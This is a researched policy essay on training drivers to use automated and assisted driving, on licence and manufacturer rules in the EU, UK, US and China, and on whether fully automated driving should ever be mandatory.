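Training can make people more confident without making them more competent. In the CHAT experiment, the drivers who had read the manual trusted the automation significantly more after the drive than before and were keener to use it, although they had checked their mirrors far less than the CHAT group. Ten uneventful minutes in an automated car probably seemed to confirm whatever they already believed. The CHAT group's ratings did not change after the same ten minutes.

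Accurate information can also mislead people through what it emphasizes. Zhang, Guo and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Singer and colleagues, accurate training that stressed what the system could do made people overconfident. A salesperson showing off a new car is likely to stress the same thing.

Shaw and colleagues describe one of their earlier experiments, in which people commuted for a week in a simulated Level 3 car. Participants' control of the car just after a takeover generally improved over the week. But they also made less effort to check their surroundings before taking over, and carried on with their other activities for longer each day, despite instructions about what to attend to.

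Something similar happens on real roads. In *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, reports on ten drivers who used a Volvo S90 with Level 2 assistance for a month. By the end, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers is a small sample, and the researchers recalculated their results after finding errors in the original data. The direction of the change is still easy to believe, because on most days a driver who looks away finds that nothing bad happens.

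### Can drivers forget how to drive?

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving feared that drivers, like surgeons, would lose skills they no longer practised. Evidence on the loss of driving skill often mixes a temporary effect with a lasting one. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Aftereffects*, note that people in simulators drive worse just after a period of automation, with delayed responses and more violent avoidance manoeuvres, and that longer periods seem to make this worse. But a driver who has been reading may react slowly for a minute without having lost any skill. *Impact of Automated Vehicle Technologies on Driver Skills*, a review by the Center for Automotive Research, states the temporary effect firmly but says only that prolonged use "may" cause a loss of skills.

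Drivers report some lasting loss of skill. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australians aged 19 to 78 whose cars had at least three assistance features. Several said they had become worse at parking or less confident about it. One man's wife, given a loan car without a reversing camera, could no longer reverse into a space as she used to. Another driver said, "I can't imagine parking without the rear-view camera".

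These are people's own impressions, and nobody tested their parking. The clearest examples involve cameras and parking sensors, which leave all the steering to the driver. They are interesting because these people had been parking regularly, but had got used to an aid and lost confidence in parking without one. However, difficulty with parking is weak evidence of whether someone could swerve safely on a motorway.

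One of the Australians thought assistance would be bad for new drivers, who need to learn what to do without it. *Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2018) gives this concern some support. It reports an online study in which initial skill mattered more than the loss of skill through disuse. If that holds on the road, the greater danger is a generation that never learns to drive well. Such drivers could make poor fallback users, since a system may hand over control because conditions have become difficult, and they might have little experience of driving even in easy conditions. But *Driving skills and vehicle automation* (2019), a summary from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), notes that earlier research had largely assumed experienced drivers, so the effect on learners remained mostly unknown.

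### The comparison with airline pilots

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than drivers. Shaw and colleagues review research showing that cockpit automation confused pilots and led to errors, and that the industry responded with rigorous training. Steve Gooding, director of the RAC Foundation, the British motoring research charity that published their report, draws the lesson that the less often people have to do a task, the more training they need for it. The 2018 study of de-skilling also included interviews with pilots, to find methods drivers could adopt for keeping up their skills.

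Some of the aviation evidence concerns missing knowledge rather than fading skill. After the fatal Boeing 737 Max crashes, reports alleged that its pilots had received only a little computer-based training, taken alone, that did not mention a new automated system on the aircraft. They would not have learned that the system existed by practicing flying by hand. The closest parallel on the road is a driver whose car gains a feature that nobody has explained to her.

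The comparison with pilots overstates what training can do for drivers. Airlines select their pilots, test them regularly in simulators and usually put two in the cockpit, where each can check the other. Britain has about 40 million licence holders, and most of them never take another driving test after they pass. But the comparison also understates how much practice drivers get. Many owners of automated cars still drive by hand to and from the motorway, so they regularly practise ordinary steering and braking, though not handling emergencies.

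Pilots high above the ground also often have time to work through a checklist, whereas a driver may have only seconds. The CHAT routine is such a checklist, and Shaw and colleagues gave drivers a minute's notice when they tested it. A Regulation 157 car may begin to stop by itself ten seconds after a takeover request, which leaves time for a quick look round but hardly for every step of the routine.

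### Would better design do more than teaching?

Improving a car's displays benefits everyone who drives it, including someone who borrows it and has never taken a course, while training reaches only the people who attend and pay attention. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite a 2015 industry report that American dealers spent about 30 minutes handing over a new car, and that time had to cover everything from the seats to the satnav.

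Carmakers could deliver training in the car instead. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined whether drivers would voluntarily engage with such training, but not whether it worked. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the research, the team used routes with only light traffic and started the lessons mid-drive, where the car was going straight and no traffic was merging. Carmakers would struggle to guarantee those conditions for every customer.

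Design is probably a better remedy for mode confusion than training, because the driver can't tell which system is on. A camera that monitors her attention can also alert her on every trip, even after she has forgotten her training. The AAA Foundation's research brief, *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2026), calls consumer education "just one means" of getting people to use the technology appropriately.

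Defenders of training reply that design can't convey responsibility. Their best evidence comes from a remote study by Chelsea DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez, *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (2022), which compared lessons about the limits of driver assistance with lessons about the driver's responsibility. The two groups ended up with similar knowledge and similar intentions to rely on the assistance, and both trusted it less in situations where it might fail.

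The difference appeared when participants in the 2024 experiment drove a simulator with driver assistance and a monitor that reminded them to keep their eyes on the road (DeGuzman, 2023, doctoral thesis). Some had learned about the system's limits, some had learned about the driver's responsibility, and some had no training. When nothing on the road hinted at trouble ahead, the responsibility group took fewer glances of three seconds or more at another task than either of the other groups. The fuller abstract of DeGuzman and Donmez's experiment also reports that the limits group took over more slowly than the untrained group. Perhaps they lost time working out whether the situation involved one of the limits they had learned.

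So a lesson about responsibility can help even when the car already monitors the driver. The experiment doesn't show whether the lesson or the monitoring helps more, because every participant was monitored. A display can also tell the driver that she is in charge, as the Ethics Commission's rule 16 requires, so the claim that design can't convey responsibility is too strong. But a short message is less likely to convince her that a car that has steered perfectly for a month still needs her attention.

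Teaching drivers what they are responsible for also has a practical advantage. A software update can change what the system does and may make a list of its limits out of date, but the driver's duty to watch the road stays the same. Drivers can know this duty and still be unable to fulfil it. If Bainbridge was right about how soon attention fades, a course won't enable people to supervise a car through a three-hour drive, and the designer has to give them more to do or stop depending on them to watch.

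## What training do regulators and manufacturers require?

Under Rule 20 of the German ethics commission, driving schools should teach the proper handling of automated systems and driving tests should examine it. More than nine years later, a motorist in Europe or North America can usually switch on such a system without having had a lesson on it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2205 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) comes closest to the rule, because it will add automation to every member state's driving test. *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), gives similar but non-binding advice to American states and Canadian provinces. AAMVA represents the officials who run licensing in both countries.

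| Rule | What it requires or recommends | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU driving licence directive | Theory questions on driver assistance and automated driving, and an examiner's judgment of proper use | Binding on member states, which must apply it from 26 November 2029 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No new test or course, but limits on marketing | Binding law that still needs detailed regulations |
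| AAMVA's guidelines | Automation in driving lessons, manuals and knowledge tests | Voluntary guidance |
| UN Regulation 171 | Free information about driver assistance, and no misleading descriptions | Binding on manufacturers that seek approval under it |
| UN Regulation 185 | Clear guidance for users of automated driving | Adopted but not yet in force |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Information for buyers about a system's limits | Binding from 1 July 2027 |

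### The driving test

Under the directive, theory tests must cover the differences between driver assistance and automated driving, and the advantages, limits and risks of each. Candidates will need to know where a system is meant to work, that it may issue a takeover request, which duties the driver keeps while it is active, and how it can affect the driver's alertness. The tests must also cover the risks of sharing the road with vehicles that use these systems, so even learners who plan to drive cars without them will be tested on automation.

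The practical test changes much less. Examiners will have to consider whether a candidate properly uses assistance and automated driving systems, along with items such as seat belts and mirrors. But the required exercises don't include taking over from an automated system, and an ordinary test car need only have four wheels and be able to reach 100 km/h. A candidate could therefore pass in a car with no automation. Governments may set stricter criteria, but requiring Level 3 cars would be expensive for driving schools and their pupils.

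Testing a real takeover during the driving exam would be difficult. The drive may last only 25 minutes, and a system built for motorway jams can be tested only in one. The directive lets examiners use simulators to test how candidates react to hazards, and a takeover request might reasonably count as a hazard.

Member states have until 26 November 2028 to adopt the necessary measures and another year to apply them. Germany's theory test already asks about driver assistance, and German officials will decide how demanding the new questions are, since the directive leaves their content and form to each country. Since 2017, German law has let drivers turn away from the road in a Level 3 car but required them to respond to takeover requests. European law will require Germany to test people on these requests about twelve years after that duty was introduced.

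Britain's Act does not add a driving test or a compulsory course. British learners study the Highway Code for their theory test, and since 2022 it has included guidance that users of self-driving vehicles should follow the manufacturer's instructions and stay fit to take back control. The government has planned to have the Act's full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Ministers could still add some training through the detailed requirements for each feature.

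AAMVA is more specific about what a candidate may use during the practical test. It classes parking assistance and cruise control as convenience technologies and wants examiners to forbid them. It classes emergency braking, blind-spot warnings and lane-keeping assistance as safety-critical, so candidates may leave them on. A car that can also make whole trips without a driver must be in manual mode. The purpose is to make candidates show they can do all the driving themselves. This is hard to combine with the European approach, because an examiner can't judge how well a candidate uses a system that must stay off.

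AAMVA instead recommends that states require driving courses to cover automation, and that instructors teach driver assistance on the road when the car has it. Its early work dealt with Levels 3 to 5, but according to its *Guidelines for Testing Drivers in Vehicles with ADAS*, its members later realised that simpler technology was already affecting their licensing programmes.

AAMVA advises states only to "promote" training for people who already drive. For employees who test automated vehicles for a company, it wants compulsory training that the company documents and summarises for the authorities. The difference is partly because test drivers supervise unfinished systems. But customers who use a finished Level 3 system also have to take over at short notice, and under these guidelines they may have had only the owner's manual to prepare them, although AAMVA itself considers familiarity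 with the manual insufficient.

### What carmakers must tell their customers

The most detailed duties concern Level 2 driver assistance. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires the manufacturer to provide free information in addition to the user manual, such as a video or a website, that a non-technical reader can understand. This information must be specific to the vehicle type and explain the driver's responsibilities, what the system can and can't do, how to override it, how it detects an inattentive driver, and what each signal means.

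Drivers don't have to read any of this material. The drafters acknowledge in their introduction that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers review and understand the material. They also saw a need to improve drivers' education and to reassess drivers, but a regulation on vehicle approval can't impose duties on drivers.

Some of the teaching must therefore happen through the car's displays. The regulation requires messages that encourage the driver to understand what the system is doing, what it can do and what she must still do herself. The status display must also be clearly different from that of any automated driving system in the same car. This should help a driver who switches from Level 3 to Level 2 after a traffic jam remember that she can no longer read a book.

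The requirements to provide information about automated driving itself are broader and vaguer. According to the FIA, the UN rules of June 2026 require clear guidance on how the system works, its limits, its operation and the necessary safety precautions. The FIA's member clubs also intend to teach drivers about these things. The Straits Times reports that manufacturers in China will have to tell buyers about any limitations in their automated systems. An authority can check fairly easily whether a manufacturer has published the right information, but it would need some kind of test to check whether a buyer has understood it.

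Some manufacturers require training. In 2021 the Chinese carmaker XPeng made owners watch a video and pass a test before they could use its motorway assistance system, Navigation Guided Pilot. Regulation 171 would permit this kind of requirement. It lists conditions that must be met before a driver assistance system becomes active, such as the driver being in the seat with the belt fastened, and it lets the manufacturer add others. Completing a tutorial could be one of these added conditions, but the regulation doesn't require it.

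The regulation does require manufacturers to have a way to keep the system off if a driver, more than once, ignores the warnings for so long that the car begins to stop by itself. The lock lasts until she next starts the car. She may remember this consequence better than a quiz, but it comes only after at least two dangerous lapses, and she can use the system again on her next trip.

### Names and advertisements

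Customers see a feature's name long before they see a tutorial. Under Regulation 171, a manufacturer's documents and educational materials for consumers may not mislead them about what a system can do or its level of automation. The drafters add that marketing should avoid terms that national authorities have judged misleading, so each country decides which terms those are.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve particular words or symbols for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. It also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse users about whether it can safely drive itself. In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers that their advertising must not exaggerate what driver assistance can do.

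California passed a law in 2022 that bars manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing a partial automation feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car drives itself. The state's motor vehicle department had separately accused Tesla of misleading advertising. In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's decision that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for driver assistance.

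A modest name for a driver assistance system can still be a poor one. The FIA warns that people who confuse driver assistance with automated driving may rely on the assistance too much, and that some may distrust it and turn it off, losing its safety benefits. A regulator can more easily ban an exaggerated name than find one that helps people judge accurately how much they still have to do.

### People whom the rules miss

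The largest group is people who already have a licence. The EU's licensing rules cover more than 250 million drivers, and hardly any of them will take the new test. The directive requires all drivers to have sufficient knowledge of the use of assistance and automated driving systems at all times. It also lets governments help drivers who "no longer display" the required knowledge to recover it. This wording suits drivers whose knowledge has faded better than those who passed their test before such systems existed and never had the knowledge.

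Rule 20 also called for general digital education, which might reach these people. In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles made a similar, non-binding recommendation that governments and others promote data, algorithmic and AI literacy along with public participation. Such education might make people more sceptical of a carmaker's claims, but it wouldn't teach them what the chimes in a particular car mean.

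Someone who buys a car second-hand may get no handover from a dealer. Regulation 171 helps a little because it requires the manufacturer's information to be free and easily accessible, but the buyer has to know to look for it. China's duty to inform buyers would be less useful to the buyer's family members, who may drive the car just as often.

Training drivers of rental cars is harder still. AAMVA observes that rental companies value convenience and speed, and will have to decide whether cars that require driver education fit their business. It expects these companies to be responsible for additional training. It also asks manufacturers to make it safe for people to move between cars with different capabilities, which would matter most to someone who drives a different model every week.

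Software updates affect even owners who learned to use their system properly. Suppose an owner learned to use a traffic-jam system that worked up to 60 km/h, and an update allows it to drive at up to 130 km/h. At 130 km/h, the car travels more than twice as far while she gets ready to take over, so she needs to look further ahead before she takes the wheel, even though the buttons and the chime are the same.

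AAMVA recommends that manufacturers keep training materials up to date as a system changes. California's 2022 law goes further for driver assistance, requiring the company to give the owner a separate notice when an update adds a partial automation feature. The notice must name the feature and describe its functions and limits. This requirement covers new features, but a change in how an existing feature behaves could be just as confusing.

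### One licence, two countries

A rental company at Munich airport could give a car with a Level 3 system for motorway jams to a woman who passed her driving test in 2005 and has never used anything more advanced than cruise control.

Her licence is valid for this car, and the new directive won't change that, because its provisions may not remove or "in any way" qualify an entitlement to drive granted before 19 January 2013. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires her to use the function as the manufacturer intended, and requires the car to alert her if her use conflicts with the manufacturer's description of the system. It doesn't require her to take a course or the rental company to give her a lesson.

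She meets a jam, presses the button and starts answering messages. When the traffic clears, the car chimes to signal that she should take over. If she mistakes this for a low-fuel warning and keeps typing, she breaks her duty to take over without delay, and her inexperience would probably not excuse her. She must also take over unprompted when the conditions for using the function are obviously no longer met. This duty is harder to apply, because a condition can be obvious only to someone who knows about it. If the system isn't designed for heavy rain and nobody has told her, she may see no reason to act when the rain starts. The car should detect the rain and hand over, so her ignorance is dangerous mainly if the car also fails to do this.

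Suppose she rents the same car in Manchester, after Britain has authorised its jam system for use with a user-in-charge. She needs no extra test or course there either. While the system drives, however, she has a user-in-charge's immunity, so she mostly needs to know what a transition demand looks and sounds like and how to respond to it. She will lose that immunity if she misunderstands the chime.

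The British renter therefore needs less training than the German one, in the same car on the same kind of road. A government that can't train millions of existing drivers can still reduce what they have to know by making their duties depend on clear signals. However, the system must then be able to detect its own limits without the driver's help.

### A licence entry or a lesson in the car?

Regulators could reach the woman with the 2005 licence by requiring a separate licence entry before anyone uses a Level 3 system. Nevada tried something similar in 2011, when the first American statute on automated vehicles required the state's motor vehicle department to create a licence endorsement for people who operate them.

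European licences already carry entries of this kind. Code 78 restricts drivers who took their test in an automatic to automatics. They can have it removed by passing another test or completing at least seven hours of training in a manual car. Code 96 adds permissions after extra training, such as towing a heavier trailer. An entry for automated driving could work like code 96, so that drivers without it would have to drive the car themselves.

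Such an entry would let a rental company check that a customer has had some instruction. Independent teachers could give the instruction and include takeover practice in a simulator, which a theory test can't offer. But a seven-hour course for 250 million drivers would take 1.75 billion hours in total. The real figure would be far lower because most of them won't use a Level 3 car soon, though anyone renting one for a weekend would need the course.

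AAMVA advises against separate licence entries until the technology has fully developed. It fears that states would create conflicting codes, making it harder for people to exchange their licences when they move. Europe would have the same problem if each government acted alone, because a national code is valid only in the country that issues it. A German permission to use automated driving would not be valid in Austria, so the EU would have to create a common code.

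AAMVA would exempt people who ride in a Level 4 or 5 vehicle that can't be driven manually. It compares them to bus or taxi passengers and doesn't want states to require that they hold a licence, be sober or have a clean driving record. Requiring a licence entry for them would defeat much of the purpose of a car that can carry people who can't drive.

The alternative is for the car to give the lesson and stay in manual mode until the driver has finished it.

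| Situation | Separate licence entry | Lesson in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Driver licensed years ago | Reaches her if the law makes the entry a condition of use | Reaches her the first time she tries the system |
| Second-hand buyer | Proves general knowledge, but not of this model | Covers this model, if the car asks every new user |
| Renter | The company can check it at the desk | Has to fit into a few minutes before she leaves |
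| Software update | Stays the same while the car changes | The car can repeat or revise the lesson |

A lesson in the car also has weaknesses. A hurried driver may tap through the screens, or one family member may pass the quiz and let the others drive without taking it. The manufacturer writes the lesson and has a commercial reason to emphasize what the system can do. Approval authorities could address this last problem by checking the lesson's content, much as they already check a car's warnings.

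On balance, it seems better to require the lesson in the car than a licence entry. The lesson covers the system that the driver is about to use, and it can change when the system does. The main advantage of a licence entry is supervised practice, but researchers have not yet shown that practice still helps when a takeover request comes months later. If they show this, the case for a European code would be much stronger, at least for systems that drive at motorway speeds.

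A short lesson could cover who is responsible while the system is on. The car could then play the real takeover request while parked, and the driver would practise taking the wheel in response. The woman in Munich would spend perhaps three minutes on this in the rental car park, and would then recognise the chime.

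## Why is fully automated driving optional when other safety systems are compulsory?

New cars sold in the European Union must now monitor the driver's gaze, brake for cyclists and warn about speeding, but nobody has to buy a car that drives itself or use automated driving in a car that offers it.

The UN, EU, German, British, Chinese and American rules on automated driving set the conditions under which companies may sell it and people may use it. Germany's Road Traffic Act, for example, permits driving with an automated function if the driver uses it as intended. None of these rules requires anyone to use automated driving, and no other country appears to require it either. Some of the rules also limit supply, as the EU does by capping registrations of most driverless vehicles and the US does by limiting Zoox's robotaxis. Because these limits allow only thousands of vehicles, a government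 could hardly require millions of people to use them.

### Fitting it, leaving it on and letting it drive

A "compulsory" safety system is usually one that manufacturers must fit. Drivers may still be allowed to switch it off, and even if they had to leave it on, they might still be able to drive the car themselves.

| Duty | Who must comply | Example | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
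| To fit the system | The manufacturer | Emergency braking in new EU cars | Override it or switch it off |
| To leave it on | The driver, or a manufacturer that may not provide an off switch | The crash data recorder in new EU cars | Drive as before while it runs |
| To let it drive | The person who wants to travel by car | None so far | Choose where to go, or travel some other way |

A government could impose any of these requirements without the others. It could require every new car to offer automated driving on motorways, and buyers would pay for the system but could still drive every kilometre themselves. If a city admitted only cars in automated mode, people would have to let the car drive there, even though manufacturers did not have to fit the system.

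The European Union's General Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*, lists "systems to replace driver's control" in the same annex as seat belts and emergency braking. But a note limits this entry to automated and fully automated vehicles, so it regulates how manufacturers build such systems without requiring them to build any.

### The Ethics Commission's reasons

The German Ethics Commission treated compulsory use as a question for a future in which machines drive better than people. Its report, published by BMVI, starts from the idea that people who take responsibility for their actions are free to use or not use what technology offers. The commission thought compulsory automation would severely restrict people's opportunities to develop, and that they would also lose the enjoyment of driving.

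They added that the general gain in safety could not "solely" justify compulsion, although a footnote there refers to an earlier passage in which they accept that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, the benefits of automated driving outweigh its risks. The word "solely" leaves open that safety might justify compulsion when combined with some further reason, such as the claims of pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. The members did not say which reasons would count.

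The distinction between warnings and commands comes from a discussion of driver assistance. A reminder to rest helps everybody, and a tired driver can ignore it, but she has no choice if the car will not start until she has taken a break. The report is inconsistent about such commands. It first says they deserve a more critical look and might be a matter for the legislature to weigh up, but a few lines later it says that commands people have to obey are incompatible with the idea of an autonomous human being.

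The second claim goes too far if it covers every command, because a red light is also a command. It makes more sense as a claim about machines that enforce commands. A driver can edge past a red light to make room for an ambulance and explain herself afterwards, but if her car will not start, she has no such choice, even if she is fleeing a fire.

The last of the Ethics Commission's reasons is that a person must not become "a mere network element". The Commission was worried about a central system that directs all traffic and records where everyone goes. It held that greater convenience and road safety could not make up for losing the freedom to travel unobserved. The quoted phrase resembles the language of German constitutional law. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court overturned a power to shoot down hijacked aircraft because it would have reduced innocent passengers to instruments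 for saving others. The Ethics Commission cites this judgment elsewhere, although automated driving is hardly comparable to shooting down an aircraft.

This is a good objection to central control, but automated driving does not require central control. The Ethics Commission itself describes a car that could drive using only its own sensors and stored information. A duty to use such a car would make the driver a passenger without connecting her to a network. A car that she drives by hand, however, can transmit her position all day if it has a mobile connection. Protecting her from surveillance therefore depends at least as much on data rules as on who steers.

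### Compulsion without a statute

The "practical inescapability" in rule 6 means that people are legally free to refuse automated driving but have no realistic way to do so. The Ethics Commission's report does not define the phrase, but two other passages help clarify it. One warns that apparently voluntary schemes, such as car insurance priced by how people drive, can also undermine freedom. The other, rule 15, treats sharing personal data as voluntary only if people have "serious alternatives", and the same test works for driving.

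Suppose the woman on the motorway lives in a village without a bus. Over twenty years, manufacturers stop offering steering wheels because few customers pay for them, the local driving school closes, and her old car wears out. Manual driving is still legal, but she can no longer do it. If she lived in a city with trams, she could at least travel without using an automated car. Whether people can avoid automated driving therefore depends partly on public transport.

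It is hard to say who has wronged her. The objection in rule 6 is to *causing* inescapability, and here each company merely stopped selling something that few people bought. The Ethics Commission gives the electronic lift as an example of a technology that people once feared, and calls it one of the safest and most heavily used means of mass transport. A lift is nearly inescapable for residents of the thirtieth floor, yet few of them think the builder has violated their autonomy. If rule 6 requires anything in such cases, it probably requires the state to keep some alternative available.

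Without automated driving, a blind person who lives somewhere with no useful public transport already has to rely on friends for lifts, even though no statute requires it. Automated driving could free her from this, but it could also make it harder for her neighbour to drive by hand. Rule 6 mentions only the kind of loss the neighbour could face, although the Ethics Commission elsewhere welcomes the mobility that automated cars could give to people who cannot drive.

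### Practical obstacles to a mandate

Even a government that rejected all these arguments would struggle to impose a mandate now. An automated driving system works only within its operational design domain, so the mandate could apply only there. If a car's system is designed for motorways in good weather, its owner still needs a licence, working controls and enough skill to drive on city streets and in snow.

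Cost is another obstacle. Laws that require manufacturers to fit safety systems usually exempt older cars. Since 7 July 2024, new cars have needed speed assistance to be registered in the EU, but owners of cars registered earlier don't have to add it. A duty to let the car drive would apply to all drivers, and most owners of older cars could comply only by buying another car or giving up driving.

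Mandates much cheaper than one for fully automated driving already meet resistance. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the dispute over the American standard that will require automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks from September 2029. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025, after its president said the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The case is on hold, and in March 2026 the transport department said it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years to comply.

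A mandate would also make a cyberattack or a shared fault more damaging. Under rule 14, automated driving is justifiable only if conceivable attacks would not lastingly destroy people's confidence in road transport. When the power cut in San Francisco left many Waymos standing in the road, people could still drive ordinary cars. If everyone had to use automated driving and one company supplied most of it, a single fault could keep nurses and firefighters from getting to work. Manually driven cars also contain software, so they would not be a perfect backup. Several independent suppliers, or an emergency exemption that let people drive manually, would reduce the danger.

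Engineers may eventually overcome these obstacles. Systems can improve in snow, prices can fall, and the Ethics Commission accepted dependence on vulnerable systems as long as the risk was low. Someone who opposes a mandate only on practical grounds may therefore have to support one later. The argument from autonomy would remain, and it can be tested against the systems that are already compulsory.

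### What European drivers already have to accept

The European Commission estimates that the General Safety Regulation's measures could save more than 25,000 lives by 2038, according to *Safer cars, safer roads*, an article by ERTICO, a European transport technology association. The table shows how much choice the regulation leaves drivers.

| System in new EU cars | All new cars since | Can the driver override it? | Can she switch it off? |
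|---|---|---|---|
| Speed assistance | July 2024 | Yes | Yes, until the next start |
| Emergency braking for vehicles ahead | July 2024 | Yes | Yes, until the next start |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists | July 2026 | Yes | Yes, until the next start |
| Drowsiness warning | July 2024 | She can ignore it | Not the system, but possibly its warnings |
| Distraction warning | July 2026 | She can ignore it | The system or its warnings, until the next start |
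| Crash data recorder | July 2024 | No | No |

Speed assistance can use warning sounds, vibration, feedback through the accelerator pedal, or direct control of the speed (European Union, 2023). According to ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, the most effective systems cut engine power at the speed limit, and the driver can override them by pressing the accelerator further. The regulation forbids any system that would stop the driver from exceeding the prompted speed, so manufacturers must leave speeding possible even though the law punishes it.

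This fits the Ethics Commission's distinction between warnings and commands, but lawmakers may have kept the override simply because speed assistance makes mistakes. If a camera mistook a 30 sign on a side road for the motorway limit, the car would slow down dangerously unless the driver could overrule it. By July 2027, the European Commission must evaluate the error rate of speed assistance in real driving, and it may then propose changes to the law. If lawmakers keep the override even after errors become very rare, that would be better evidence that they value the driver's freedom for its own sake.

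Approval authorities also had to collect figures on how long drivers leave speed assistance on before switching it off. These figures matter because requiring a system achieves little if people switch it off at the start of every trip. The usual compromise is to turn the system back on each time the car starts, so that drivers who don't want it must make a small effort on every trip. Switching off emergency braking or emergency lane keeping also takes a sequence of actions, and drivers cannot switch off both systems at once.

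The step of 7 July 2026 introduced emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists and the distraction warning, along with changes to visibility, tyres and pedestrian protection (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who has been looking down, for example at her lap, for 3.5 seconds (European Commission, *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...*, 2023). At 130 km/h, she travels 126 metres in that time. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. The system may use a camera but may not identify her from her face, and it can only warn her.

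The regulation also requires an interface that makes it easier to install an alcohol interlock, a device that keeps a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. It does not require the interlock itself, and the EU has gone no further for ordinary motorists. An interlock would be much like the Ethics Commission's example of a car that will not start for a tired driver.

The driver can overrule any system in the table that can brake the car or limit its speed, and the systems she cannot switch off only observe or record. On this evidence, European law on cars is closer to the Ethics Commission's view than the long list of compulsory equipment suggests. The law treats professional drivers differently, because buses and heavy lorries must have speed limiters that their drivers cannot override by pressing harder on the pedal.

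### Stability control is harder to refuse

Electronic stability control, which is also compulsory, doesn't fit this pattern so well. When a car turns more or less sharply than the driver is steering, a computer brakes individual wheels to correct its path and can reduce engine power. No driver could do this, since one pedal brakes all four wheels. NHTSA found, according to the Federal Register, that the technology cuts fatal single-vehicle crashes by 55 per cent for passenger cars and 50 per cent for light trucks and vans.

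Transport Canada's *Technical Standards Document No. 126, Revision 3* (2025), which reproduces the American standard, allows but does not require manufacturers to include an "ESC OFF" control, so they may sell a car whose stability control is always on. If there is a switch, a lamp must normally stay lit while the system is off, and the system must come back on at the next start, except in certain four-wheel-drive settings. The standard gives the driver no right to override the system during a skid.

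The computer decides how to brake each wheel, but the stability rules protect the driver's choice of direction. In the main test, a machine steers the car sharply one way and then the other. The car must stop rotating soon afterwards, but it must also have moved at least 1.83 metres sideways (1.52 metres for heavier vehicles) just over a second after the steering began. Without the second requirement, a manufacturer could pass the test with a car that barely turned when a driver tried to avoid a child.

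The American emergency braking standard may leave drivers even less choice than the European one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic emergency braking* includes an exemption that lets workshops give police cars a way to temporarily deactivate the braking. This exemption would probably be unnecessary if manufacturers could offer every driver such a switch.

### Is assisting different from replacing?

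One possible explanation is that compulsory systems assist a driver while automated driving replaces her, and that only replacement threatens her freedom. The law partly supports this. A driver with emergency braking still chooses her speed, lane and route, and remains accountable for them. When an automated driving system is active, she chooses little besides the destination.

But driver assistance already replaces the driver for short periods. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* targets crashes in which drivers brake too weakly or not at all. If the driver does nothing, the car does all the braking. Lawmakers could extend this gradually, first by removing the off switch, then by blocking speeds above the limit, and finally by requiring something like the guardian angel that Maurer and colleagues tested, which the driver cannot overrule. The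 driver would still steer most of the time, but the car's computer could override her.

No single step in this series turns assistance into replacement, so the two differ in degree. That difference can still matter, just as children differ from adults even though childhood ends at no exact age. A more useful test is whether a system stops drivers from doing something they want to do, and for how long. Almost nobody wants to skid, which probably explains why stability control without an off switch causes so little resentment. Some people want to speed, and a fixed speed limiter would frustrate them on many trips. A mandate for fully automated driving would stop people who enjoy driving from doing it at all on any trip it covered.

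By this test, the law has good reason to treat fully automated driving differently from emergency braking. A mandate for fully automated driving might still be justified, but the case for it would have to be much stronger. Whether a large reduction in deaths could be enough is a separate moral question.

### The vaccination comparison

The Ethics Commission came close to supplying such a justification itself. In discussing how to program cars for unavoidable crashes, it argued that minimising the number of victims could be acceptable if the program lowered the risk to every road user equally, because nobody knows before the crash who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers the general risk, and said that being vaccinated is in everyone's interest.

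The members were not discussing compulsory automated driving at that point. But if lowering everyone's risk can justify a legal duty to be vaccinated, it could arguably also justify a duty to let the car drive. Most people would consider an injection more intrusive than a ride in an automated car. A person who objects to letting the car drive can also take a train where there is one, whereas a general vaccination duty applies to her wherever she goes. However, a vaccination takes a few minutes, while an automated-driving mandate would affect daily life for decades.

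The comparison also depends on whether a mandate would lower everyone's risk. Suppose an average driver causes 0.5 crashes per million kilometres and is involved in another 0.5 that other people cause. A very careful driver causes only 0.2 but is still involved in 0.5 that other people cause. These numbers are invented, and the table gives the total number of crashes each person is involved in per million kilometres.

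| Situation | Careful driver | Average driver |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone drives manually | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Everyone must use a system that causes 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Everyone must use a system that causes 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

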